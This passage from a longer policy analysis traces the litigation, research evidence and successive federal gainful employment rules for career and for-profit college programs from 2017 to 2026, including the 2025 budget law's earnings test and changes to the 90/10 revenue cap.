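Eighteen states sued the Department in 2017 over the delays. They argued that it had effectively rewritten the rule without the required negotiations and public comment, had not justified the changes, and had unlawfully failed to calculate the next scores. The Department replied that its notices were exempt from those procedures and that the 2014 rule did not require it to take any specific action on the scores.

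Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dismissed the case on June 26, 2020, five days before the repeal took effect. She ruled that the states lacked standing, so she did not decide who was right. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. The states said they were losing tuition at their public colleges, wasting state grants on bad programs and spending more on fraud investigations. In *State of Maryland v. United States Department of Education* (2020), Jackson found each injury either too speculative or self-inflicted. She also held that states could not bring this kind of suit against the federal government on behalf of their residents.

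Jackson said that the states' claims might have merit and that someone else might have standing. Another judge had already allowed former students to challenge the delay of the borrower defense rule, which covers loan forgiveness for defrauded students, and the Department lost that case.

The states appealed, but then argued that the repeal had made their case moot, the opposite of what they had told Jackson. In December 2020 the D.C. Circuit vacated her ruling and told her to dismiss the case as moot. In a second *State of Maryland v. United States Department of Education* opinion, she complained that this practice "rewards gamesmanship". After three years of litigation, no court had decided whether the delays were legal.

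The cosmetology schools had sued over the same rule and won within the first half of 2017. A college can easily show that a rule harms it, because it has to comply or lose money. Students and states that lose a rule's protection have to show what would have happened if officials had enforced it, which is much harder.

The lawsuits against the repeal itself ran into the same difficulty. The American Federation of Teachers and its California affiliate sued in January 2020, along with two of their members, Isai Baltezar and Julie Cho, who were planning to borrow for career programs. California sued separately in March. In September, Judge Edward Davila dismissed most of the claims in *American Federation of Teachers v. DeVos* (2020) for lack of standing. The plaintiffs said the repeal had deprived them of the disclosures, but Davila reasoned that nobody had a right to any particular piece of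 information, because the 2014 rule let the education secretary choose what the template contained. That flexibility, which had been convenient for the officials who wrote the rule, made it harder for students to defend the rule in court.

The claims about cutting off aid to failing programs were also rejected for lack of standing. One claim in the unions' case survived, which was that the Department had relied on unnamed sources and unexplained "analyses" in the repeal.

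The Biden administration kept defending the repeal in court, which annoyed the American Federation of Teachers. In October 2021 the Department said it was writing a new rule and would ask the court to send the repeal back to it. The unions withdrew in November, leaving only Baltezar and Cho as plaintiffs. In *American Federation of Teachers v. DeVos* (2022), Judge Davila refused the Department's request because the Department did not plan to reconsider the repeal or bring back the 2014 rule. He added that reconsidering the repeal might be largely futile without Social Security's data, and he put the case on hold.

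The 2023 rule replaced the repeal in July 2024. On January 7, 2025, 13 days before Donald Trump returned to office, Davila dismissed *Baltezar v. Cardona* as moot. Baltezar and Cho had warned that the repeal could come back if a court or the Department undid the 2023 rule. Davila answered that the Department could rescind the 2023 rule only through notice and comment, which made a reversal less likely.

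## What the 2014 rule changed at colleges, before and after its repeal

The 2014 rule was repealed before any program lost federal aid under it (Kelchen and Liu, 2022, *Did Gainful Employment Regulations Result in College and Program Closures?*). Programs lost aid only after repeated failures, and the Department published only one set of scores. By July 2019, it had decided only 101 of the 326 appeals that colleges filed over those scores (Federal Register, 2019).

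Colleges still seem to have reacted. Some closed programs that scored badly, and others cut their prices or shut down years before the first official scores came out. It is harder to say how much of this the rule caused, because for-profit colleges had many other problems at the time.

### Closures after the 2017 scores

Kelchen and Liu checked which of 4,998 undergraduate programs at 1,462 for-profit colleges were still open in February 2019. The Department keeps a database of closed colleges, but to find closed programs they had to search college websites, old copies of web pages and the Facebook pages of small family-run schools, as Kelchen (2019) describes in *New Working Paper on the Effects of Gainful Employment Regulations*.

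They then compared programs just above and just below a threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. For example, a program whose graduates spend 7.9% of their earnings on loan payments is probably about as good as one where they spend 8.1%, but the first passes outright and the second may not. If programs just above the threshold close more often, the score is the likely reason.

Programs that passed were much less likely to close than programs that did not. Closure rates did not differ consistently between failing programs and those in the zone, the rule's warning category. So colleges seem to have reacted more to whether a program passed than to how far it fell short.

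This is a little surprising because, as Kelchen points out, Donald Trump was about to take office when the scores came out, so colleges had no good reason to expect to lose aid. He suggests that accreditors or state agencies may have encouraged colleges to drop their weak programs. Owners may also have learned from the scores, since few had reliable data on what their graduates earned.

The method measures the effect on programs near the threshold, so it can't show what happened to the very worst ones. It also includes only programs that had scores in 2017, by which time many weak colleges had already closed.

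In Education Next's *Strong Hand of Regulation Protects Students* (2018), Kevin Carey of the think tank New America wrote that most colleges shut their failing programs once the final list came out. He concluded that the rule had "worked just as intended". Kelchen and Liu's results point the same way but do not show that most failing programs closed.

### The warnings of 2012

Colleges got their first warning in 2012, five years before the official scores, when the Department sent them preliminary results for each program on the three tests in the 2011 rule. Judge Contreras struck down those tests that summer, so a bad result carried no penalty, but the Department was clearly going to try again.

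Oviedo (2025), in *Equilibrium Effects of Quality Regulation of For-Profit Higher Education*, uses these letters to study what the threat of a rule did. He leaves out selective colleges and those that teach mainly online, and concentrates on colleges that draw most of their students from nearby. He counts a for-profit college as "targeted" if at least one of its programs fell short in the 2012 letters, and compares what happened to targeted colleges and others:

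- Targeted colleges became about 5 percentage points more likely to close in the first year than other for-profit colleges in the same state, and the difference persisted.
- Targeted colleges that stayed open cut their prices by 4% and lost 20% of their new students within a year, compared with public colleges in the same area. Both declines continued.
- For-profit competitors that had not received a bad letter raised their prices by about 5%, though that first-year estimate is imprecise. They did not lose students as a result.
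- Enrollment at nearby public and nonprofit colleges rose by 2% to 4%.

The price cuts make sense because charging less reduces students' debt fairly quickly, while raising graduates' earnings would take years. Oviedo cites interviews from before the letters went out in which college officials said they mainly planned to cut prices.

The estimate for closures is the most convincing of these. Because Oviedo compares colleges within the same state and year, a better local job market or a tougher state government should affect both groups. But the targeted colleges were worse on average, so pressure from investigators, accreditors and disappointed students might have closed them even without the rule. The gap in closures was widest in 2015. Oviedo attributes this to the Department confirming the new rule, but Corinthian Colleges, a large chain that had faked its job placement rates, closed its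 last campuses that April.

The enrollment estimate is weaker because it compares for-profit colleges with public ones, so any scandal that put students off for-profit colleges in general would look like an effect of the letters. Oviedo himself doubts that many students knew about the letters. He thinks the disclosures that colleges still had to make about typical debt hurt their reputations.

If Oviedo is broadly right, the largest effects of the gainful employment rules came from a version that a court had already struck down, and studies that start with the 2017 scores would miss most of those effects.

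### Why else the sector shrank

For-profit colleges lost far more students over this period than Oviedo's or Kelchen and Liu's results could explain. According to Education Next's *Can For-Profit Colleges Rebound?* (2019), their enrollment grew from 403,000 in 2000 to 1.7 million in 2010, then fell to 915,000 by the spring of 2018. These figures count students at one point in the year, so the 2010 figure is lower than the 4.0 million who enrolled at any time during 2010–11.

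The decline started well before the 2014 rule took effect. Much of the earlier boom had coincided with a bad economy, when people who had lost their jobs went back to school. As the job market improved, fewer needed to. The number of people aged 18 to 24 was also falling, and community colleges were competing harder.

Two big chains, Corinthian and ITT Technical Institute, also collapsed amid scandals, stranding thousands of students. The government had fined Corinthian over its job placement rates. ITT had used high-pressure recruiting, and the government had cut it off from student aid. ITT blamed a "regulatory assault", but the actions against both companies concerned their conduct, not their programs' debt-to-earnings rates.

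States and accreditors were also getting stricter. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia were investigating Career Education Corporation, another chain. California required for-profit colleges to keep their default rates below 15.5% to receive state aid, compared with a federal limit of 30%.

Carey noticed that many of the programs that did badly in the Department's early estimates belonged to companies that later got into trouble, including Corinthian, ITT and Career Education Corporation. That is good evidence that the debt-to-earnings formula identified bad colleges, but it also makes the rule's effect harder to isolate, because the colleges most threatened by the rule were also the most likely to fail without it.

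The 2014 rule probably contributed to some closures. In December 2015 the cooking school Le Cordon Bleu blamed federal regulation for closing its 16 US campuses, which had more than 17,000 students, according to the American Action Forum's *Regulation's Recipe for Failure Chokes Business and Hurts Students* (2016). The school was expensive and cooking jobs pay poorly, which is the combination the rule was written to catch. But the company had an obvious reason to blame the government for the closures.

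The sector kept shrinking after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule. These are the numbers of full-time-equivalent students at colleges that take Title IV aid, added up from Lightcast's *Talent Shortages and Student Outcomes Report* (2025):

| Type of college | 2012–13 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 2.15 million | 1.26 million | −41% |
| Public | 11.47 million | 10.56 million | −8% |
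| Nonprofit | 3.45 million | 3.82 million | +11% |

Part of the shift comes from colleges that changed category. Grand Canyon University became a nonprofit, and Purdue, a public university, bought Kaplan University and turned it into Purdue Global. The table counts their students in a different row even though they didn't change colleges.

### Where the students went

The main argument against the rule was that closing bad programs would leave poor students with nowhere else to enroll. The 2014 rule never cut off any program's federal aid, so the best evidence on this comes from the 1990s crackdown on colleges with high loan default rates.

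In *Where Do Students Go When For-Profit Colleges Lose Federal Aid?*, Cellini, Darolia and Turner (2020) used records of students with Pell Grants to compare counties before and after a for-profit college was sanctioned. The sanctioned colleges lost 68% of their annual enrollment. Local community colleges offset 60% to 70% of the loss, and total enrollment in the county fell by 2%.

The 2% figure is small partly because the sanctioned colleges enrolled a small share of the county's students. About a third of the students who would have gone to a sanctioned college did not enroll at a community college instead. Some may have enrolled elsewhere, and others probably gave up on college.

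Students who moved to community colleges were less likely to default on their loans. The sanctions also hurt for-profit colleges that weren't sanctioned. In *What Happens to Students When the Federal Government Sanctions Colleges?*, Darolia found that these colleges lost about 2% of their Pell students when a local competitor was sanctioned, perhaps because students became suspicious of the whole sector. Oviedo found that after 2012, competitors instead kept their students and charged more. The results may differ because conditions had changed between the two periods. Darolia warns that community colleges now get less public support and that some may not have room for more students, while students have many more online options.

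In a report funded by a foundation tied to the for-profit colleges' trade group, the labor market data company Lightcast gives a lower figure for the share of displaced students who re-enrolled elsewhere: 40% to 60%. It cites the 2020 study, but the range matches the 2016 working paper by Cellini and colleagues, who later revised their estimate upward. Both the 2016 and 2020 versions compared enrollment totals, which include people who had not yet started, rather than following individual students out of closed colleges.

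The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment records, and SHEEO, an association of state higher education officials, studied 143,215 students who were enrolled at 467 colleges when they closed between 2004 and 2020. Of these students, 83% were at for-profit colleges, according to CC Daily's *For students experiencing a college closure, it's a tough road back* (2022), and more than two-thirds went through an abrupt closure. A follow-up found that they were 50.1% less likely to earn a credential than similar students whose colleges stayed open, according to SHEEO's *Study finds students experiencing college closures are 50% less likely to earn a credential*.

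Most of these closures had other causes, so they do not measure the harm the 2014 rule did. They do show that how a program ends matters. The 2014 rule's repeated warnings would have given colleges time to stop enrolling new students and let current ones finish, whereas students cannot finish at a chain that collapses overnight.

In the 2019 repeal, the Department argued that closures left many students stranded. It had canceled the loans of more than 15,000 people whose colleges had closed and who had not enrolled elsewhere within three years. But these automatic cancellations went only to people who had not re-enrolled, so the figure doesn't show how many students did. The Department's argument that other programs had limited capacity was stronger. Of the 18,184 career programs it counted at nonprofit institutions, apparently including public ones, only 3,708 had groups of ten or more graduates.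 A student who loses a for-profit program may find that the nearest alternative is tiny or full.

### Whether the alternatives were better

Losing a program does students less harm if a nearby program is better. Cellini and Turner (2019), in *Gainfully Employed?*, linked the Education Department's student records to tax records to find out what for-profit students gained. Their data covered 1.4 million for-profit students who left career programs between 2006 and 2008, according to their 2017 presentation slides.

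Researchers compared the change in earnings before and after college for certificate students at for-profit colleges with the change for similar students at public colleges. The for-profit students were 1.5 percentage points less likely to have a job, and those with jobs earned 11% less. The for-profit students had also usually borrowed more.

The Department dismissed research of this kind in 2019, objecting that the years after 2008 were a recession, that matching students by age and zip code was too crude, and that outside researchers could not check the data. The recession is a poor objection to this comparison, since public college students graduated into it too. The objection to the matching is stronger, because students who choose an expensive for-profit program over a cheap community college may differ in ways the records don't show, and these differences could account for some of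 the 11%.

The Department had a stronger case against an Obama-era claim that graduates of nearly three quarters of for-profit programs earned less than high school dropouts. The comparison multiplied dropouts' weekly pay by 52, which assumed they all worked every week of the year, and its earnings figures for the programs included people who had quit as well as those who finished.

Lightcast's best argument is that students at for-profit colleges are more likely to finish. Of the students who started at two-year for-profit colleges in 2015–16, 63.6% had earned a credential within eight years, compared with 29.2% at public two-year colleges. Some of this gap exists because most of the for-profit credentials were certificates, which are quicker to finish than the associate degrees that most community college graduates earned. But a student who leaves a for-profit certificate program for a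 community college and never finishes may well end up worse off. Black and Hispanic students would bear more of that risk, because they made up 58% of students at two-year for-profit colleges in 2022–23, compared with 40% at public ones.

Oviedo weighs the gains and losses using a model of how students choose colleges and how colleges set prices. He estimates that the 2011 tests, at the strictness colleges faced in 2012, lowered the total earnings gains from college by 0.45% but narrowed the gap in returns between low- and high-income students by 5.7%. In his model, a stricter rule would have improved both. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because the model does not reproduce the price rises he found at competing colleges, which were one of the rule's main costs to students.

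### After the repeal

No published study seems to have tracked whether the programs that closed came back after 2019. The closest evidence is Oviedo's count of new colleges. About 60 for-profit colleges opened each year before the 2012 letters and about 15 a year afterward. After the rule was repealed, closures fell back but openings did not recover.

Brookings warned in 2018 that the for-profit sector's cycle of boom, scandal and bust, which it traced back 75 years, would continue without effective federal regulation. The boom had not returned by 2022–23, when enrollment was 41% lower than ten years earlier.

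The 2014 rule may have kept affecting colleges after its repeal. Reopening a program is harder than keeping one going, since the college has to hire teachers again and get approval from its state and accreditor. Owners also had good reason to doubt that the repeal would last, and the Biden administration did issue a new rule. An investor deciding in 2019 whether to open a college might have stayed away as much because of a possible new rule as because of the old one.

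But the other explanations are just as plausible. Unemployment was very low in 2019, and the reputations of Corinthian and ITT had deterred many students. Without a record of which programs reopened and why, we can't tell how much of the missing growth was due to the rule.

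## The rule returns and Congress writes an earnings test, 2021 to 2026

The Biden administration took almost three years to replace the rule that Betsy DeVos had repealed. The new rule, published in October 2023, took effect on July 1, 2024, less than seven months before Donald Trump returned to office. His administration defended the rule in court, although the events of 2017 had made another repeal seem likely, and a Republican Congress put a similar earnings test into law.

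### The 2023 rule

Career programs now had to pass two tests. The debt test used the 2014 formula without the warning zone. A program failed if its typical graduate's loan payments took up more than 8% of earnings and more than 20% of discretionary earnings. A program with payments at 10% and 25% would have been in the zone under the 2014 rule but failed under the 2023 rule.

Under the new earnings test, the Department compared the median earnings of a program's graduates, three years after they finished, with the median for workers aged 25 to 34 in the same state who had only a high school diploma. If the graduates earned less, the program failed.

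A program that failed the same test in two of three consecutive years lost all Title IV aid, including Pell Grants. A program that failed the debt test one year and the earnings test the next kept its aid. After a single failure, the college had to warn current and prospective students.

The earnings test covered the main gap in the 2014 rule, which let very low-paying programs pass if they were cheap enough. In 2019 the Department compared two Colorado massage therapy programs, including one at a community college that had passed the 2014 rule. Graduates of both earned so little that both programs would probably have failed an earnings test. State and local subsidies make a program cheaper without raising its graduates' earnings.

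Only career programs could lose aid, but the Department also planned to calculate both measures for nearly every program that took Title IV aid and to publish the results. It called this Financial Value Transparency. Students could then compare a for-profit program with a degree at a public or nonprofit college, which DeVos had complained they couldn't do under the 2014 rule.

Officials had also learned from losing the Social Security data in 2018, so the 2023 rule referred to a "Federal agency with earnings data" instead of naming one. The Department planned to use Internal Revenue Service tax records.

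### The Trump administration defends the Biden rule

The 2023 rule threatened beauty schools most. The Department of Education later estimated that 99% of the cosmetology certificate programs it could test would fail. The American Association of Cosmetology Schools sued in December 2023, and two for-profit beauty school companies, Ogle and Tricoci, sued in March 2024. They argued that "gainful employment" had nothing to do with debt ratios or the pay of high school graduates. After the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* that June, they added that the Department could no longer claim that Congress had implicitly left the definition to it.

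When Trump took office, the Department asked the court to pause the case so the new administration could decide its position, according to WICHE's *American Association of Cosmetology Schools v. U.S. Dept of Ed*, an entry in a policy tracker kept by an interstate higher education commission. In May 2025 the administration defended the rule. Republic Report (2025), a site critical of for-profit colleges, noted that the filing began by describing the government's duty to be "a good steward of taxpayer dollars". Government lawyers also asked the judge to keep the reporting requirements even if he struck down the tests for career programs, Inside Higher Ed reported.

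The administration gave up little by doing this, because it was already planning to revise the rule and losing the case could have narrowed its power to write a new one.

Judge Reed O'Connor, a George W. Bush appointee, ruled for the Department on October 2, 2025, in *American Association of Cosmetology Schools v. United States Department of Education* (2025). He began with the ordinary meaning of "gainful", which dictionaries, including a legal one from 1968, define as profitable, advantageous or lucrative. That definition supported the Department's view that a program does not prepare students for gainful employment if it leaves them worse off than before and unable to repay their loans. The association had argued that the phrase could only mean what it meant in 1965. O'Connor answered that it had "always meant profitable employment".

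O'Connor also had to decide whether the Department could turn that meaning into a formula. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court had recognized that a statute can still give an agency discretion. He found such discretion in the Higher Education Act, which lets the secretary issue regulations needed for "the sound administration of the financial aid programs".

This is firmer support than the 2014 rule received. The judges who upheld that rule decided only that the Department was allowed to read the words this way, while O'Connor thought it was the best reading. A later secretary who wanted "gainful employment" to mean any paid job would have to argue against his ruling. But O'Connor is a district judge, so other courts don't have to follow him.

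The schools' most practical complaint was that hairdressers earn much of their income in cash tips that never appear in tax records. The Department relied on a study that estimated unreported tips at about 8% of cosmetologists' income. It had also measured earnings a year later than under the 2014 rule, which raised the figures for low-paying programs by about 20% and more than offset the missing tips. The same study suggested that colleges' own surveys were much less accurate than tax records. When colleges appealed their scores under the 2014 rule, the earnings they reported were about 82% higher than Social Security's figures.

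O'Connor also accepted the Department's answer on student background, which was that programs and colleges affected graduates' outcomes more than demographics did. In 2019, when it was defending the repeal, the Department had given the most weight to demographics.

Jason Altmire, who leads the main association of for-profit colleges, said he was confident that the Trump administration would replace the rule with a fairer one for all schools, Higher Ed Dive reported. The cosmetology association, now called the American Association of Career Schools, appealed with Ogle and Tricoci on November 24, 2025. They hired Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, according to the American Association of Career Schools' *Appeal of Gainful Employment Decision* (2025). Mondaq's *Higher Education Litigation Summary* (2025) lists the appeal as No. 25-11303 in the Fifth Circuit. In July 2026 the Department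 was still citing O'Connor's decision in support of its new rule, so the appeals court had apparently not overturned the decision by then.

### The earnings test in the 2025 budget law

Congress had acted while the case was still pending. Trump signed the 2025 budget law, Public Law 119-21, on July 4, 2025. It is better known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and the Department calls it the Working Families Tax Cuts Act. Under one section, a degree program whose graduates earn too little can no longer offer federal loans.

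For undergraduate degrees, the comparison group is working adults aged 25 to 34 with only a high school diploma. For graduate degrees and graduate certificates, it is working adults of the same age with only a bachelor's degree. A program that falls short in two of three years loses Direct Loans for at least two years. Supporters call this the "Do No Harm" standard.

Congress's earnings test is very close to the one in the 2023 rule, but The Century Foundation lists three differences. Congress included no debt test, let failing programs keep their Pell Grants, and left out undergraduate certificates.

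Congress also applied the test to public and nonprofit colleges. That addressed DeVos's objection to singling out for-profit colleges, and some conservatives became enthusiastic about the test. In *Beauty schools don't want accountability for high student loan debt*, an opinion piece on the conservative website The College Fix, Gillen (2026) called it one of the best parts of the law.

Leaving out undergraduate certificates was strange, because they are the programs most likely to fail an earnings test. About 1.4 million students a year use federal aid to attend them. The Century Foundation estimates that a quarter of these students are in programs whose typical graduate earns no more than someone with only a high school diploma. According to *Department of Education's Final Regulation Weakens Minimum Earnings Standard* (2026), a critique from the student advocacy group TICAS, Senate Republicans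 explained in a published FAQ that the existing gainful employment rule would continue to cover certificates. A Republican law therefore relied on a Biden regulation for the programs that most needed a test, and repealing the regulation without replacing it would have left those programs with no test.

### Agreement in January 2026

The Department convened negotiators in January 2026 to turn the law into regulations and revise the 2023 rule. The negotiators on the 2011 rule and the 2019 repeal had failed to agree, but this committee reached consensus within a week.

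On January 9 the facilitator asked everyone to vote by thumb, with a thumb down blocking consensus and a sideways thumb counting as abstaining. Nobody blocked it, and one negotiator abstained. Some commenters later claimed that the negotiator who abstained had said she was coerced. The Department replied that she had only said she was told certain compromises would disappear if the committee failed to agree. That threat was serious because, without consensus, the Department could have written its own proposal.

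The Department published the consensus text in April and changed it after the public comments. The final rule gave beauty schools more time and failing programs more ways to keep Pell Grants. The U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Accountability Provisions of the Working Families Tax Cuts Act* (2026), a fact sheet, calls these changes minor. TICAS thinks the Department "significantly watered down" the rule.

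### The 2026 rule

The Department published the final rule on July 1, 2026. It removed the debt test and applied the earnings test to nearly every program that takes Title IV aid. For undergraduate certificates, which Congress had left out, it relied on the words "gainful employment". The test works as follows:

1. The Department finds the median earnings of a program's graduates in the fourth tax year after they finished. It counts only those who are working and not enrolled in college.
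2. It compares the result with the median for working adults who have only a high school diploma, or only a bachelor's degree if it is a graduate program. The benchmark is for the college's state or for the whole country, depending on where the college's students come from.
3. If the graduates earn less, the program fails for that year, and the college must warn students.
4. If the program fails again within the next two years, it loses Direct Loans.

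A failing program usually keeps its Pell Grants. It loses them only if, in two out of three years, programs with two failures account for more than half of the college's aid recipients or aid money. Even then, the college's other programs keep their aid. Under the 2023 rule, a college that failed a similar standard would have lost all aid for every program.

A college can also avoid the Pell penalty. After a program's first failure, the college can agree to bar the program's students from federal loans for at least five years. Colleges that have stayed out of the loan program for the previous five years are exempt. A college can instead close the program gradually and keep the program's aid for up to three years while current students finish.

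Most of the rule takes effect on July 1, 2027, but the part that ties Direct Loans to the earnings test took effect on August 31, 2026. The Department plans to run the first test in early 2027, and the first programs could lose access to Direct Loans in the 2028–29 award year. Until July 2027, the 2023 rule applies to career programs unless their college adopts the new rule early.

The 2023 rule will therefore probably end as the 2014 one did, without cutting off any program. A program had to fail twice to lose aid, and the Department was slow to produce results. Colleges had already reported their data, but in July 2026 IHEP, a higher education research institute, was still urging the Department to publish them (*How ED's Final Accountability and Transparency Rule Will Help Students*, 2026).

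### Programs A and B under each rule

The two invented programs from the 2014 example show how much the standard has changed. Program A's graduates still earn $22,000 and pay $1,500 a year on their loans. Program B's graduates still earn $40,000 and pay $7,000. Suppose workers with only a high school diploma earn $30,000.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 rule | Passes | Fails on debt |
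| After the 2019 repeal | No test | No test |
| 2023 rule | Fails on earnings | Fails on debt |
| 2026 rule | Fails on earnings | Passes |
| What the program can lose under the 2026 rule | Direct Loans | Nothing |

Each program gets opposite results under the 2014 and 2026 rules. To pass under the 2026 rule, Program A's college would have to raise its graduates' earnings by $8,000, and cutting tuition would not help. Program B would still pass if its college doubled its prices, because the Department no longer counts debt.

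The 2023 rule is the only one that both A and B would have failed. After two failures, each would have lost all Title IV aid. Under the 2026 rule, A would lose its loans but probably keep its Pell Grants. A's tuition is low enough that Pell Grants could cover much of it, so its college might even agree to give up the loans after the first failure.

### Who gains from the change

The Department expects for-profit colleges to fare better than under the 2023 rule, with 18.0% of their students in failing programs, down from 29.9%. At public colleges, the share rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. At private nonprofit colleges, the share of aid going to failing programs rises from 0.8% to 3.9%. Across all colleges, the share of students in failing programs falls slightly, from 4.8% to 4.2%.

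The Department attributes for-profit colleges' gain mostly to an easier earnings test. Graduates have an extra year to get raises before the Department measures their pay, and those who aren't working no longer count. Failing programs can also keep their Pell Grants in more cases. Even so, students at for-profit colleges are still the most affected, and are ten times as likely as students at public colleges to be in a failing program.

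The Department also expects the 2026 rule to cost $1.5 billion more than the 2023 rule on loans made from 2027 to 2036, and $8.8 billion more in Pell Grants over the same ten years. These amounts are savings the government would have made if the Department had enforced the 2023 rule. They are not increases over current aid, because the 2023 rule had not cut off any program.

The 2026 rule is harsher on some programs. About 163,000 aid recipients attend public and nonprofit programs that would fail it but would have kept their aid under the 2023 rule. Bachelor's programs in drama, associate programs in teacher education, and master's programs in mental health are among the most affected. Many of these are 10 to 20 times more likely to fail than before, largely because most were at public and nonprofit colleges, where failing used to carry no penalty.

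### Objections and replies

Critics who wanted a stricter rule objected most to the loss of the debt test. The Century Foundation counted 259 programs, with about 169,000 aid recipients, that would pass the earnings test but fail the debt test. The typical graduates of these programs owed $1.09 for every dollar of yearly earnings, compared with $0.40 across higher education. Graduates of a criminal justice bachelor's program at Bryant & Stratton College, for example, typically earned $32,100 and owed $49,800.

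The Department replied that Congress had chosen an earnings test, that calculating debt rates required a lot of extra data, and that new federal limits on graduate borrowing made a debt test less necessary. But it said it still considered the debt rates worth the resources they had required. The graduate loan limits don't help the criminal justice students, who are undergraduates. They also don't depend on what graduates will earn. At more than 94% of dental programs, most borrowers will reach the $200,000 limit, although dentists typically earn $158,100 five years after graduating and can probably afford more debt. Congress's preference is the Department's strongest reason, but it applies only to the degree programs and graduate certificates that the law covers. The Department could have kept a debt test for career programs under its older authority.

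The second big complaint was that failing programs would lose access to loans but not Pell Grants. Students can receive Pell Grants for only a limited time, so a student who uses them on a bad program has less eligibility left for a better one. The Century Foundation found that about a quarter of the programs that would fail both the law's test and the 2023 rule take in more money from Pell Grants than from loans, so losing only the loans might not change much. The Department answered that Congress had specified loans, and that a program without loans can't leave students with federal debt they can't repay. Colleges must also tell students how much Pell eligibility they have left, which helps but leaves students to judge the program themselves.

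The Department's delay for beauty schools is harder to justify. For 20 fields in which most workers report tips, including cosmetology and massage therapy, it will not count results based on earnings from 2025 or earlier. The 2025 budget law lets workers deduct tips from their taxable income, and the Department expects them to report tips more fully from the 2026 tax year onward. It also wanted to avoid a large number of appeals. But it still believes that underreporting is small, and it calculated that raising cosmetologists' recorded earnings by 8% would lower their programs' failure rate by only 8 or 9 percentage points. TICAS cites an analysis by the PEER Center, a research group, which found that these 20 fields contain 39% of all aid recipients in failing programs. Small programs could wait as long as four years.

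Schools complained instead that the rule was too strict. The Department expects 840 of the 900 cosmetology certificate programs it can test, or 93%, to fail. Many owners warned of closures and a shortage of hairdressers. The Department pointed out that only 58% of the 1,450 cosmetology certificate programs that receive federal aid would fail, because many are too small to test or don't use federal loans. It also cited a study in which about 86% of cosmetology programs in Texas operated without federal loans. The study covers only one state, but it suggests that people can train as hairdressers without borrowing from the government.

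Other commenters defended low-paid work that they thought society needed, such as teaching, social work and religious ministry. The Department said that it couldn't measure social value and had no authority to set different benchmarks for different fields. It argued that students need enough income to repay their loans even if their jobs are useful. This is a fair argument about loans, but it doesn't show that the programs are bad. The exemption for colleges that don't offer federal loans will spare about 600 religious programs.

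A few commenters wanted the Department to compare students' earnings before and after the program. It refused, partly because many students come straight from high school and have no earlier earnings worth comparing. Others wanted it to adjust for race and sex. In response, the Department cited studies in which differences in student background did not explain programs' earnings once researchers had accounted for the state and the type of program. This was close to the Biden administration's position.

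The high school benchmark has a weakness of its own. Someone who finishes a certificate at 19 is about 23 when the Department measures earnings, while the comparison group is aged 25 to 34 and has had more time to get raises. A program for recent high school graduates could fail because of this age gap even if it helped them. Requiring two failures in three years would not fix the problem, because the gap is there every year.

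### What survived

In 2026 the Department defended the idea, which it had abandoned in 2019, that "gainful employment" gives it the power to judge programs by results. It wrote that, even without the 2025 budget law, a career program must on average leave students better off financially than if they had never enrolled. To support its authority, it cited an article co-written by Dan Zibel, chief counsel of Student Defense, which had sued over the 2019 repeal.

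| | 2014 rule | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earnings test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Programs that can lose aid | Career programs | Career programs | Nearly all programs |
| Aid that a failing program loses | All Title IV aid | All Title IV aid | Direct Loans, and sometimes Pell Grants |
| Legal basis | "Gainful employment" | "Gainful employment" | The 2025 budget law for degrees and graduate certificates, "gainful employment" for undergraduate certificates |

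The last row matters most for how long the rule will survive. An education secretary can't repeal the earnings test for degrees, because Congress wrote it into law. Congress could still change it more easily than most laws, because the test passed through budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster and would be available to a later majority too.

The test for undergraduate certificates still rests on a regulation, which a future secretary could repeal through the usual rulemaking. According to IHEP, the Department estimates that 27.6% of undergraduate certificate students are in programs that would fail, compared with 3.9% of associate degree students and 0.6% of bachelor's degree students. The programs most likely to fail therefore have the test that is easiest to remove. The Fifth Circuit appeal matters because certificates would also be affected if a court rejected the Department's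 authority over career programs. The Department says the practical effect would be limited to certificates, but most beauty schools offer certificates.

A future administration could also bring back the debt test for career programs, and O'Connor's ruling would help if it survives the appeal. But the Department has stopped requiring colleges to report what students owe to the college itself, which the old formula included. To restore the test, a secretary would have to write a new rule and then start collecting that information again before publishing any scores.

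## Why other protections against for-profit colleges lasted or fell

If legal form decides how long a rule lasts, the earnings test for degrees, which is in a statute, should outlast the one for undergraduate certificates, which is in a regulation. Congress and the Department have also protected students from for-profit colleges through other statutes and regulations, under the same presidents. How long those protections lasted gives some idea of how much legal form matters.

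### The 90/10 cap

Since 1992, for-profit colleges have had to earn part of their revenue outside Title IV. Congress first set the minimum at 15% and lowered it to 10% in 1998. The reasoning is that a course worth its price should attract at least a few students who pay for it themselves or whose employers pay for it.

For decades the cap treated GI Bill benefits and military tuition aid as outside money, although they also came from the federal government. Each dollar of these benefits let a college take nine more from Title IV, so recruiters targeted veterans. In 2014 the Center for Investigative Reporting found more than 133 schools that would have exceeded the cap if military benefits had counted as federal money.

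Attempts to close the 90/10 loophole failed in 2015 and 2020, according to ClearanceJobs' *American Rescue Plan Stops Scams from Targeting Veterans with 90/10 Loophole Provision* (2021). Congress closed it in March 2021, in a pandemic relief law, after the Democratic senator Tom Carper struck a deal with the Republicans Bill Cassidy, James Lankford and Jerry Moran. The Senate approved the final wording by voice vote. Under the deal, the Department could not start negotiating the regulations until October 2021, and the change applied only to fiscal years starting in 2023 or later. *90/10 Provisions of American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 Brings Major Change* (2021), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes this delay as key to getting the provision through.

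The House Republicans' first version of the 2025 budget law would have abolished the cap (Urdan, 2025, *Who Loves Ya, Baby?*) and removed "gainful employment" as a condition of aid (News From The States). The final law did neither.

Three days after Trump signed the budget law, the Department of Education made the cap easier to meet. Its *Classification of Revenue Under Title IV* (2025) let colleges count income from online programs that don't qualify for Title IV toward their 10%, even for years that had already ended. The Biden administration had ruled this out, but only in the explanatory text published with its 2022 regulation, so the Department had a reasonable legal argument for the change.

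The Department made more changes on March 10, 2026, without announcing them. Colleges no longer have to look for federal money that is missing from the Department's official list. They can also count income from some courses that their Title IV students need, such as a separate CPR certificate that a nursing program requires. Cooley's *Department of Education Updates 90/10 Guidance* (2026) warns that one of the changes seems to conflict with the regulation, and that the Department could reverse any of them without notice. The cap is still 90%, but a college can now meet it by counting money that would not have counted in 2024.

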